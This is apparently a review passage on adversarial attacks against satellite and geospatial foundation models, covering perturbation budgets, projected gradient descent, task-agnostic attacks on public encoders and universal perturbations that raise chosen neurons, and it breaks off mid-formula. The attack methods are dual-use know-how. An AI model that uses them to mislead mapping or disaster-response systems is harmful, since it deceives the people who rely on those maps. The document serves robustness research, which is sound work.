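# Adversarial robustness of remote-sensing and geospatial foundation models

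## Satellite foundation models and adversarial perturbations

A geospatial, or remote-sensing, foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained mainly on satellite or aerial images, that users adapt to tasks such as mapping floods, outlining buildings or answering questions about a scene. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, usually small or natural-looking, chosen to make the model err. Most research on these perturbations concerns everyday photographs. Perturbations matter for overhead imagery because many users now build on the same few pretrained networks, so a weakness in one may affect the tools that depend on it.

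The field is young but already has many models. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces its development from convolutional networks, through the transformers that gradually displaced them from about 2022, to the vision-language models that emerged in 2023. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, August 2026) rates 89 models for ease of use and finds that nearly a third give practitioners no support beyond source code.

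### How overhead images differ from photographs

Overhead images are much less likely than ordinary photographs to have a main subject, a clear up and down, or objects in front of others. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *RemoteCLIP* that few objects are hidden in a view from above, and they rotate their training images by quarter turns so that the model learns to ignore orientation. Yang and colleagues add that many scenes have no obvious foreground object, only a large, repetitive background.

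Scale also varies far more. *Scale-MAE* (Reed, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 0.3 metres to 1 kilometre for ground sample distance, the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. An image of 100 by 100 pixels can therefore cover anything from 900 square metres, less than an Olympic swimming pool, to 10,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Jamaica. At 30 metres, a common resolution for free satellite data, a single pixel covers as much ground as that whole image does at 0.3 metres.

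An ordinary photograph records red, green and blue, while Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, some of them outside visible light, at resolutions of 10, 20 and 60 metres (Cong, Khanna and colleagues, 2022, *SatMAE*). Imagery with bands beyond the visible three is called multispectral. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out microwaves and form an image from what the ground reflects, so they work at night and through cloud. Multispectral and radar products often store physical measurements instead of 8-bit colour values, so the perturbation budgets described below need restating for them. Satellites also return to the same place at irregular intervals, and many tasks depend on comparing images from different dates.

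### How one encoder comes to serve many tasks

The pretrained part of a satellite foundation model is the encoder. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches (often 16 by 16 pixels), turn each patch into a list of numbers, and then update each list over many layers using all the others. The result is an embedding, a numerical summary of what the image contains. A much smaller component, the head, turns the embedding into an answer. The encoder and head together form a downstream model.

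Cazares (2026), writing from Google's public-sector arm in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, describes a separation of duties in which a large organisation pays for pretraining and a domain expert adds a head and trains it on a small set of labels. The same encoder can take different heads to classify scenes, label every pixel, or draw boxes round objects. Without a head, an analyst can still compare the embeddings of one place on two dates, treating a large distance as a sign of change, or search an archive for images with embeddings similar to that of a given example.

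The compute needed to train a foundation model is a strong reason to share one. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*, spent about 58,000 GPU-hours training the larger version of Prithvi, IBM and NASA's jointly developed model. Adapting it can take very little data and compute. Development Seed's tutorial *Evaluating Foundation Models Trained with Earth Observation Data* starts with 22 satellite images of a place in Pakistan around the time of the August 2022 monsoon flood. Prithvi turns overlapping groups of three images into 19 embeddings, and a simple classifier learns from 11 of them to tell cloudy, pre-flood and post-flood scenes apart. It classified 5 of the other 8 correctly. With Clay, another open model, the same kind of classifier got 9 of 10 right. These tests are too small to rank the two encoders, but they show that the user trains only a small part of the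 finished system.

In that exercise the encoder was frozen, meaning its weights did not change. Other users fine-tune, training some or all of the encoder along with the head. The difference matters for security because a private system with a frozen public encoder uses the same encoder that anyone can download. Cazares lists confidentiality as a benefit of the separation of duties, since the provider never sees the user's labels or purpose, but this protects only the head and does not hide a public encoder. Development Seed also warns that nominally identical imagery from two data services can differ enough in its pixel statistics to lower a frozen encoder's performance, a problem closer to natural corruption than to attack.

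### Three families of models

**Masked-image models** learn from unlabeled images by reconstructing hidden parts. The masked autoencoder, the usual design, hides some of an image's patches and passes only the visible ones to the encoder. A decoder then reconstructs the hidden patches, and training reduces the squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels. After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

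SatMAE applied this method to satellite data in 2022. For multispectral input, Cong and colleagues sort the bands into groups, give each group its own first layer, and add a code identifying each patch's group. Scale-MAE, also from 2022, takes only red, green and blue bands, but it scales its position codes to the area of ground an image covers, so that the encoder can distinguish small areas from large ones. Prithvi-EO-2.0 takes short time series in six bands (blue, green, red, near-infrared and two in the shortwave infrared) at 30-metre resolution. Szwarcman and colleagues pretrained it on 4.2 million samples from around the world, each with images from four dates. It can also use an image's date and location when these are available.

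*TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains separate compressors that reduce each 16-by-16 patch to one token from a fixed vocabulary of about 16,000. The main model then predicts hidden tokens, which turns reconstruction into a classification problem. Because the training data align Sentinel-2 images with Sentinel-1 radar, elevation, land-use maps and captions, the model can learn to predict one kind of data from another. It can also generate a missing kind of data and use it as additional input.

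**Contrastive image-text models** learn which caption belongs to which picture. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image-text pairs from the internet, is the parent of most of them. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. For a batch of *N* pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the embeddings of image *i* and caption *j* (their dot product), divided by a learned constant that sharpens or softens the comparison. The image-to-text half of the loss, which Liu and colleagues set out in full, is then

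$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{ii}\Big)$$

Half of the training loss falls as each image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch, and the other half does the same from text to image. The trained model can then classify an image without further training by checking whether its embedding is closer to that of "an airport" or "a harbour".

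RemoteCLIP starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on overhead images. Captioned satellite images were scarce, so Liu and colleagues wrote rules that turn the labelled boxes in existing detection datasets into sentences, bringing the total to 165,745 images with five captions each. GeoRSCLIP also fine-tunes CLIP, but on more data. In *RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues filtered about 3 million overhead images out of public web collections and added 2 million machine-captioned images from remote-sensing datasets.

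**Vision-language assistants** hold a conversation about an image. They join an image encoder to a large language model through a small connector that translates image embeddings into a form the language model can process. *GeoChat* (Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues, 2023) was trained on about 306,000 image-instruction pairs. It answers questions, captions regions and gives object positions as coordinates in its text. *TEOChat* (Irvin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) handles sequences of up to eight images and can identify, for example, which buildings a hurricane damaged.

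Both assistants use CLIP's image encoder, which OpenAI trained on web images, and keep it frozen. GeoChat changes only the position codes, which it stretches to accept larger pictures. The reliance on CLIP is probably the most important fact about the family for robustness, because an attacker can get the exact visual front end of either assistant by downloading CLIP.

| Model | Family | Image input | Public weights |
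|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE (2022) | Masked image | Red, green and blue in one version; groups of Sentinel-2 bands in another | Yes, non-commercial licence |
| Scale-MAE (2022) | Masked image | Red, green, blue | Yes, non-commercial licence |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 (2024) | Masked image | Six bands, visible to shortwave infrared | Yes, open licence |
| TerraMind (2025) | Masked tokens | Sentinel-2 optical, Sentinel-1 radar, elevation | Yes, open licence |
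| RemoteCLIP (2023) | Image-text | Red, green, blue | Yes |
| GeoRSCLIP (2023) | Image-text | Red, green, blue | Yes |
| GeoChat (2023) | Assistant | Red, green, blue | Code released; Irvin and colleagues ran the trained model |
| TEOChat (2024) | Assistant | Up to eight images in red, green, blue | Yes |

Cazares (July 2026) places SatMAE among the early models. Prithvi and TerraMind remain in use. Sedona, Blumenstiel and Adriko taught both at a 2026 training school and built practical exercises on TerraMind (*Geospatial Foundation Models*, 2026). They describe TerraMind in their slides as the first model of its kind to outperform a fully trained U-Net, a conventional segmentation network, on a benchmark of nine tasks, so the advantage of foundation models over older methods is recent and may be narrow. *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations* (2026) cites the newer models OlmoEarth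 v1.1, THOR and TESSERA, all from 2026. *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing such models, also cites TerraFM, as well as a NeurIPS 2026 position paper entitled *No one knows the state-of-the-art in geospatial foundation models*.

Google keeps DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations model private and publishes a worldwide dataset of its embeddings. Users never submit images to the model, so an attacker who wanted to mislead them with altered pixels would have to tamper with the imagery before Google processed it.

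General-purpose encoders, which learn from everyday pictures, also do well on overhead images. According to OpenAI's figures, as reported by Liu and colleagues, a simple classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings reaches 98.1 percent accuracy on EuroSAT and 94.9 percent on RESISC45, two standard sets of labelled overhead scenes. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of one large network on a 62-class satellite dataset. The network scored 77.84 percent when it started from SatMAE's weights, 76.91 percent when it started from a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, and 62.48 percent with no pretraining. So for images in red, green and blue, an encoder can learn most of what it needs from ordinary photographs. These accuracy figures don't show whether encoders trained on photographs and encoders trained on satellite images also share weaknesses.

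### Perturbations and budgets

Let *f* be a model, *x* an image and *y* the correct answer. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget, which limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε in either direction. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of an airfield with one of a lake. The formula also assumes that the attacker can edit the digital file, which someone who can only paint a roof or park a decoy cannot do.

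In an ordinary image file, each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by up to 16, about 6 percent of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Budgets of 8/255 (about 3 percent) and 4/255 (about 1.6 percent) are also common, and the changes they allow are harder to see.

Slight changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up over many values. GeoChat reads images of 504 by 504 pixels in three colours, or 762,048 values. Random noise raises the loss through some values and lowers it through others, so its effects largely cancel, but an attacker shifts every value in the direction that raises the loss. If each value shifts by a small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the model's sensitivities to the individual values. That sum can be large even when each sensitivity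 is tiny, because it has hundreds of thousands of terms.

Projected gradient descent is the standard method for finding such a change. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises, and moves every value a small step α that way. Any value that has strayed outside the budget goes back to its edge. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats, often for ten steps or more:

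$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π returns each value to the budget and to the valid range of 0 to 255. With a budget of 16 levels and a step of 2, a value that starts at 120 and rises at every step reaches 136 after eight steps and can go no higher. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading, because this version increases the loss. A targeted attack does use descent. It must produce one chosen wrong answer, such as "farmland" for an airfield, so the attacker computes the loss for that answer and takes steps to reduce it. Targeted attacks are generally harder than untargeted ones, which succeed with any error.

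### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient in that formula requires access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole target, both encoder and head, and can compute the gradient exactly. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither part. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has the public encoder the target was built from, but not the finished model.

An agency might download Prithvi and fine-tune it on private labels to map flooded roads. Its staff can run white-box tests. An outsider who correctly guesses that the agency used Prithvi has grey-box access, and one who doesn't know what model produced the maps has black-box access. Because many encoders are public, the grey-box case deserves more attention here than it would for a system one organisation built from scratch.

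An attacker without access to the target model (the victim) can compute a perturbation on another model (the surrogate) and apply it to the victim's input. The attack transfers if it succeeds on the victim. The surrogate may be closely related to the victim, such as the victim's own encoder before fine-tuning, or the two may share neither architecture nor training data. Because "transfer" covers both cases, a claim that an attack transfers means little unless we know how similar the two models are.

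### What a success rate measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Depending on the study, that goal may be any wrong label, one particular wrong label, a missed object or a changed answer from an assistant.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on which images are counted. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. After an attack, it labels only 20 of those 80 correctly, and the 20 it originally got wrong are still wrong. If researchers count only the images the classifier originally got right, the attack succeeded on 60 of 80, or 75 percent. If they count every wrong answer after the attack, the success rate is 80 percent, but a quarter of those errors were there before the attack.

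The success rate expected from random guessing differs by task. An attack that reduced an assistant to guessing would flip about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions, but would produce a chosen label out of 45 only about 2 percent of the time. Relative to chance, a 40 percent success rate on the targeted task would therefore be a much stronger result than 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions. Success rates from different studies are comparable only when the goal, the choice of inputs, the budget and the attacker's access all match.

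## Why an attack on a shared encoder can reach the tasks built on it

A head receives only an image's embedding. If the encoder is public and frozen, an attacker can compute exactly what a private head will receive, and can change the pixels until the embedding is far from its clean value. The attacker does not need to know whether the head maps floods or counts aircraft, because either would receive an embedding that misrepresents the scene. Whether the head's output changes depends on how far and in which direction the embedding moves. For a linear head, the simplest kind, a short calculation gives the shift required.

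### How far an embedding must move

A linear head has one weight vector for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of its vector with the embedding. The highest score wins. Suppose an image shows an airfield, and "airfield" leads "farmland" by 0.3. An attack adds a shift Δ to the embedding, and the lead becomes

$$0.3-\|w_{\text{farmland}}-w_{\text{airfield}}\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$$

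where θ is the angle between the shift and the wrong-class direction, which runs from the airfield weights to the farmland weights. Let the difference between the two weight vectors have length 1 and the shift have length 0.8. The label flips only if 0.8 cos θ is greater than 0.3, so the cosine must exceed 0.375.

That means an angle of less than 68 degrees, and a random direction in three-dimensional space would fall within that angle nearly a third of the time. But many encoders produce embeddings with 768 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their typical cosine is 1/√768, or about 0.04, so a random shift of length 0.8 changes the lead by about 0.03, a tenth of what the attacker needs. A head with 45 classes has 44 wrong-class directions instead of one, but the extra chances hardly help when the required cosine is ten times the typical value,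 so the attacker needs a shift with structure rather than a random one.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that a linear classifier keeps its answer *y* if the shift in the embedding *g* satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

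Here *f* is a class's score, and the minimum runs over all the wrong classes *j*. In the airfield example, where farmland is the closest wrong class, the right-hand side is 0.3. A shift shorter than that cannot flip the label, whatever its direction, but a longer one might. A companion theorem covers other tasks, including regression. It limits the average rise in loss under attack to the encoder's average sensitivity times a factor that grows with the head's weights, which is a reason to keep those weights small.

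Nern and colleagues tested the guarantee on an encoder already hardened by adversarial training, which here meant training on attacked ImageNet images. They froze the encoder and trained linear heads for new datasets. On Intel Image, a set of landscape and street photographs, 56.2 percent of the images met the guarantee's condition, and all of those withstood the attack. Accuracy under attack was 85.3 percent, so the condition missed many images that were also safe.

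More worryingly, they found that the encoder was easier to attack on unfamiliar images. They measured its sensitivity as the largest embedding shift an attack could produce within the budget, averaged over a dataset. It was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on the enlarged thumbnails of CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Under attack, the heads' accuracy fell from 92 to 16 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 87 percent to zero on Fashion-MNIST. Satellite images also differ from ImageNet photographs, so an encoder hardened on photographs might well lose its protection on satellite images.

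Few encoders have such hardening to begin with. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of image data, that an encoder can be optimal on clean images and still leave the models built on it open to attack. It also proves, in the same setting, that those models can inherit robustness from an adversarially pretrained encoder.

### Giving the shift a direction

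Feature attacks use projected gradient descent as before, but maximize the change in the embedding instead of the task's loss. Each gradient passes back through the encoder, so the perturbation follows directions in which the encoder is unusually sensitive. Pretraining makes an encoder sensitive to the differences between kinds of image, and heads rely on those same differences. The resulting shift is therefore far more likely than a random one to move the embedding toward a wrong class.

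In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) make the shift even more damaging by first subtracting the average embedding of a set of ordinary images, which leaves what distinguishes this image from the rest. They then minimise the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of that remainder. In one test on DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, the similarity fell from 1 to −0.8, so the attacked remainder pointed largely in the opposite direction.

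Reversing an embedding can damage many heads at once. Suppose the airfield's lead of 0.3 comes entirely from the centred embedding, and the attack changes that embedding so that its cosine with the original is −0.8 and its length stays the same. The reversed part alone turns the lead into −0.24. The perpendicular part may raise or lower this, but the attack uses no knowledge of the class weights, and the same arithmetic applies to any other linear head on that encoder. Reversal is only part of the explanation, because in another version of the attack the cosine fell only to −0.3 and the classifier did even worse.

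A shift chosen without regard to the task is less likely to fool a head that depends on a faint property of the image. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) found in *Backbone is All You Need* that such a shift fooled two-class heads only 28 to 51 percent of the time, far less often than attacks that took the task into account.

### Results on general-purpose encoders

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token, and most models add a class token for the whole image. Segmentation heads, which label every pixel, depend on the patch tokens. An attacker has to choose which tokens to disturb. Pulfer and colleagues tested these choices on a small DINOv2 with frozen weights, using 50 gradient steps and a budget of 8/255. They adjusted every attack to the same overall distortion, equivalent to a typical change of about 2.5 levels out of 255 per colour value.

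Disturbing the patch tokens worked best. It cut classification accuracy from 96.3 to 0.1 percent and the segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack that used the segmentation head lowered the segmentation score slightly more but left classification accuracy at 40.6 percent, so using knowledge of one task made the attack less effective on the other. The same classifier had kept 95.8 percent accuracy after heavy JPEG compression, so its resistance to ordinary degradation did not indicate resistance to adversarial attack.

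Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) had already found much the same pattern with a simpler attack in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. The attack tries to move an image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. It starts by adding random noise, because the clean image gives it no distance to increase, and then takes 20 steps within a perturbation limit of 8/255. They compared it with attacks designed for each task.

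A third approach disrupts attention, the mechanism by which each patch's token draws information from the others. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) reduce the overlap between the last layer's attention weights for the clean and attacked images, so that weight moves from patches that mattered to patches that did not. They combine this with a standard attack on the embedding. All the results below are for the small DINOv2 model.

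| Study and task | Clean | Attack without the task | Attack using the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues: classification accuracy, PascalVOC | 96.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pulfer and colleagues: segmentation overlap, PascalVOC | 81.4% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues: classification accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues: segmentation overlap, ADE20K | 42% | 1% | 1% |
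| Silva and colleagues: segmentation overlap, ADE20K | 42% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues: depth error (higher is worse) | 0.49 m | 1.54 m | 2.60 m |
| Silva and colleagues: depth error (higher is worse) | 0.49 m | 1.46 m | 2.60 m |

Attacks made without knowledge of the task were almost as effective against classification and segmentation as attacks aimed at those tasks. But in depth estimation they roughly tripled the error, while an attack on the depth head increased it more than fivefold. Silva and colleagues also found that the best point of attack varies with the task. Shifting the embedding did more harm to classification and retrieval, which depend on the image as a whole, while disrupting attention did more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are. Many uses of overhead imagery, such as outlining buildings or tracing roads,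 also depend on where things are.

Attacking an encoder can also harm systems that have no trained head. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked CLIP's image encoder, its accuracy at matching photographs to class names fell from 55.95 to 0.03 percent. They also attacked DINOv2 in image retrieval by embedding, which analysts use to search satellite archives. In a search for pictures of the same place in an archive of Oxford buildings, the retrieval score on the easiest queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6. The score for a much larger DINOv2 fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so size gave only slight protection.

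Attacking an image encoder also degrades language models that rely on it, but affects some tasks more than others. PaliGemma, a Google model, joins a language model to SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP. Pulfer and colleagues reduced PaliGemma's caption score on a standard metric from 131.4 to 16.4 by attacking SigLIP alone. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9 to 76.0 percent, still well above guessing, perhaps because many of these questions can be answered without the picture. *Dithering Defense* (2026) points out that SigLIP stays frozen inside PaliGemma, so developers cannot harden it by adversarial training without retraining the whole model. GeoChat and TEOChat likewise keep their encoder, CLIP, frozen.

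Hardening an encoder does not necessarily protect the heads built on it either. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to those of the clean originals. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 1 to 73 percent under the embedding attack, but was still only 2 percent under an attack that used the classification head. The linear example suggests that shortening the shift helps against an attacker who does not know the wrong-class direction, but an attacker who knows that direction needs only a short shift.

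### Choosing the wrong answer without knowing the task

An attacker can aim for a specific output without access to the head, even though an encoder has no classes. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* with what they call a threat image, a picture of what they want the model to report. They change other images until their embeddings match that of the threat image. If the match is exact, any head, linear or not, must produce the same output for both images.

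The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce a separate perturbation for each image. Its loss is twice the distance between the attacked image's embedding and the threat image's embedding, plus the size of the change to the pixels. Training it requires the public encoder and some images, but no labels or task head.

The main experiments covered ten encoders with different pretraining methods and three image datasets, each with ten classes. Averaged over the encoders, the attack produced the chosen class for 61 to 100 percent of images, depending on which dataset the attacker trained on and which the victim used, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The lowest figure came from training the generator on CIFAR-10 and attacking a classifier of animal photographs. A single perturbation shared by all images did much worse, averaging between 9 and 76 percent in settings where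 the generator reached nearly 100.

These rates are high for a targeted attack, but the ten encoders were small networks pretrained on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images. The more relevant test is on CLIP, where Lei and colleagues reached 68 to 100 percent on the same three datasets. A head that sorts overhead scenes into 45 or 62 classes might be harder to steer to a chosen class, because an imperfect match could be assigned to more classes that are neither the true class nor the target.

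### What happens when the victim's encoder is different

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker and the victim use the same encoder weights. Attacks transfer much less well between encoders with different weights. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 encoders and found that transfer was moderate at best and followed no clear pattern, although it was somewhat more likely between different sizes of the same model. They then allowed a larger distortion, about 6.4 levels out of 255, and tested attacks computed on an encoder called iBOT against DINOv2. DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 90.5 to 85.5 percent. It fell to 39.2 percent when they used a more elaborate method that randomly transforms parts of the image before computing each gradient. Low transfer in a simple test may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a robust encoder.

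The pretraining objective alone can greatly affect how well an attack transfers between encoders. The small encoders that Lei and colleagues attacked shared an architecture and a training set, yet the success rate of attacks transferred between pairs of them ranged from below 4 percent to almost 100 percent. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work by Katzir and Elovici, who concluded that nobody can reliably predict whether a given adversarial image will fool an unseen model. This uncertainty is an obstacle for an attacker who has only one attempt.

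Fine-tuning lies between these cases, because the victim model starts with the weights the attacker has and then changes them. Many models are fine-tuned from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained to outline objects in photographs. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used only the public SAM to attack a version adapted to medical scans, changing each pixel value by at most 10 levels out of 255. A simple embedding attack reduced the medical model's overlap score from 81.88 to 40.83. Fine-tuning had altered the gradient at each layer, so the best direction for attacking SAM was no longer the best for attacking the medical model. The score fell to 5.22 when the attack started from a pattern that worked on many photographs and added noise to the layers' contributions, so that the perturbation did not depend on SAM's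 exact gradients. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included an attack on SAM-Road, a descendant of SAM that finds roads in satellite images. The attack reduced the share of the true road network that SAM-Road found from 67.9 to 20.0 percent.

Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning protects. Pulfer and colleagues used perturbations from the original DINOv2 to attack versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 10.4 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and 92.4 percent after full fine-tuning. But the targeted attack of Lei and colleagues still succeeded on 84 to 100 percent of images, on average, after users had fine-tuned the encoder. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) also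 reports that attacks using only the public encoder were almost as strong as white-box attacks, however the victim model had been tuned.

The amount of retraining probably explains much of this. Lei and colleagues attribute their result to how little the encoder's weights changed, and they fine-tuned on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. The attacks also differed, as those on SAM's descendants used larger budgets and two of them were designed to still work after fine-tuning. Adapting a satellite model with a few hundred labels is closer to the STL-10 case, so fine-tuning may not protect the adapted model.

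### Predictions for geospatial encoders

These results suggest what should happen when an attacker computes a perturbation on an encoder trained on photographs and applies it to a satellite model. Three differences should weaken the attack:

- **Pretraining images and objective.** A masked-image model trained on satellite data will probably be sensitive to different patterns from CLIP. Even encoders that share their training photographs often resist each other's attacks.
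- **Input bands and patch embedding.** The patch embedding is the first layer, which turns each patch's pixel values into a token. Prithvi's takes six bands, and a perturbation computed on CLIP covers only the visible three. The attacker must leave the infrared bands alone or guess what to do with them.
- **Full fine-tuning.** It changes every layer, though the protection may be small when the labelled data are few.

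Attacks should transfer between models that share weights. An encoder that starts from CLIP or ImageNet weights keeps some of the original model's sensitivities, and a frozen layer keeps all of its own. Satellite images look unlike ordinary photographs, which could make these attacks either weaker or stronger. Xia and colleagues found that attacks transferred most easily to models derived from SAM when the task's images resembled ordinary photographs. But Nern and colleagues measured the greatest sensitivity on unfamiliar images, so an encoder trained on photographs may be easier to disrupt when it is used on satellite images.

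| Satellite model | Link to a photograph encoder | Predicted transfer from that encoder |
|---|---|---|
| GeoChat, TEOChat | CLIP's image encoder, frozen | Strong |
| RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP | Start from CLIP, then train on overhead images | Moderate, falling as the weights change |
| SatMAE and Scale-MAE, visible bands | Same three bands, different images and objective | Weak |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, TerraMind | Different bands, images and objective | Weakest |

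The table ranks only attacks that begin from photograph encoders, so a model that ranks low in it is not necessarily safe. An attacker with grey-box access to a system built on Prithvi can compute the perturbation on Prithvi itself, in all six bands. The linear-head argument then applies, and fine-tuning is the only one of the three obstacles that remains. If experiments found that perturbations computed on CLIP fooled models built on Prithvi as often as they fooled models built on RemoteCLIP, shared weights could not be the main reason that attacks transfer.

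## Experiments that carry attacks from general-purpose encoders to remote-sensing image models

Two recent experiments measured how well attacks transfer between models for overhead images, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, a pattern computed on everyday photographs lowered the accuracy of aerial-image classifiers by an average of 39 points on one dataset and 54 on another, even when the pattern came from a different network. In the second, attacks that almost destroyed one model's performance lowered other models' scores by only about 4 percent. Neither experiment used a geospatial foundation model, so they test the predictions above only indirectly.

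### Classifier attacks up to 2023

In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trace research on attacking satellite-image classifiers to a 2018 paper by Czaja and colleagues. For their own benchmark, they trained 23 classifiers on half of AID, a set of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes such as airport, farmland and port. Nineteen were convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters across the image, and four were transformers. They ran five attacks, using each classifier as the surrogate and testing the resulting adversarial images on all the others.

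When the attacker had access to the target model itself, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Under AutoAttack, which combines several methods, even the best classifier scored below 0.05 percent. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the image in a single step as large as the perturbation budget allows. It left most classifiers above 50 percent accuracy with a small budget and brought most of them below 30 percent with larger ones.

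Perturbation size mattered even more for transfer. Small FGSM perturbations had almost no effect on classifiers other than the surrogate, while larger ones did moderate damage. Transfer also depended on architecture. Perturbations computed on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, worked well on the four other ResNets in the benchmark, but attacks transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers.

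Mei and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attack better, particularly when the attacker has no access to the victim model. Their choice of surrogates may explain part of this advantage, because each transformer faced attacks from 19 convolutional surrogates and only three other transformers, so most of the attacks came from an unrelated design. The white-box rankings are mixed. A transformer was the most robust classifier against one optimisation-based attack, but the five most robust against ten-step projected gradient descent were all convolutional.

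### One pattern for every aerial image

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, studied a grey-box setting in which the attacker has only a public network and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker never sees an aerial image or the victim model's class list or trained head. They used four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19.

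This attack produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern for all images, whereas most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Once the attacker has the pattern, they can attack another image by adding the pattern to it, without further access to any model.

The method, adversarial neuron manipulation, works by forcing chosen neurons to abnormally high values. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the network's embedding, of which ResNet50 has 2,048. In the simpler version, the attacker picks one neuron at random, measures its mean and standard deviation over ImageNet photographs, and sets a target τ well above its usual range. The attacker then looks for the pattern δ that brings the neuron closest to the target across the whole set of photographs *D*:

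$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(\tau-\phi(x+\delta)\big)^2$$

Here φ is the neuron's value. Projected gradient descent minimises the objective over small batches of photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255.

The attack works best when its target is well above the neuron's mean activation, but not extremely high. One ResNet50 neuron had a mean activation of 0.247 and a standard deviation of 0.195. Aiming at the mean left the victim model's accuracy at 86.48 percent. Aiming one standard deviation higher reduced it to 58.19 percent, and aiming ten standard deviations higher, at about 2.2, reduced it to 5.33 percent. Targets between 10 and 5,000 reduced accuracy less than the 2.2 target did, even with longer runs.

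The linear-head arithmetic from the previous section shows why changing a single neuron can be enough to change the predicted class. If the neuron's activation rises from 0.25 to 2.2, the gap between two class scores changes by 1.95 times the difference between the classes' weights on that neuron. If farmland's weight were 0.2 higher than the airfield's, the gap would shift by 0.39 in farmland's favor, which would overturn the airfield's lead of 0.3.

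#### Choosing twelve neurons

The stronger version raises twelve neurons together. It starts with one neuron and repeatedly adds the one that has the highest mutual information with the group so far. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Bai and colleagues assume that neuron values follow a normal distribution, which gives

$$I(\Omega;\phi)=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det(\Sigma_\Omega)\,\det(\Sigma_\phi)}{\det(\Sigma_{\Omega\cup\{\phi\}})}$$

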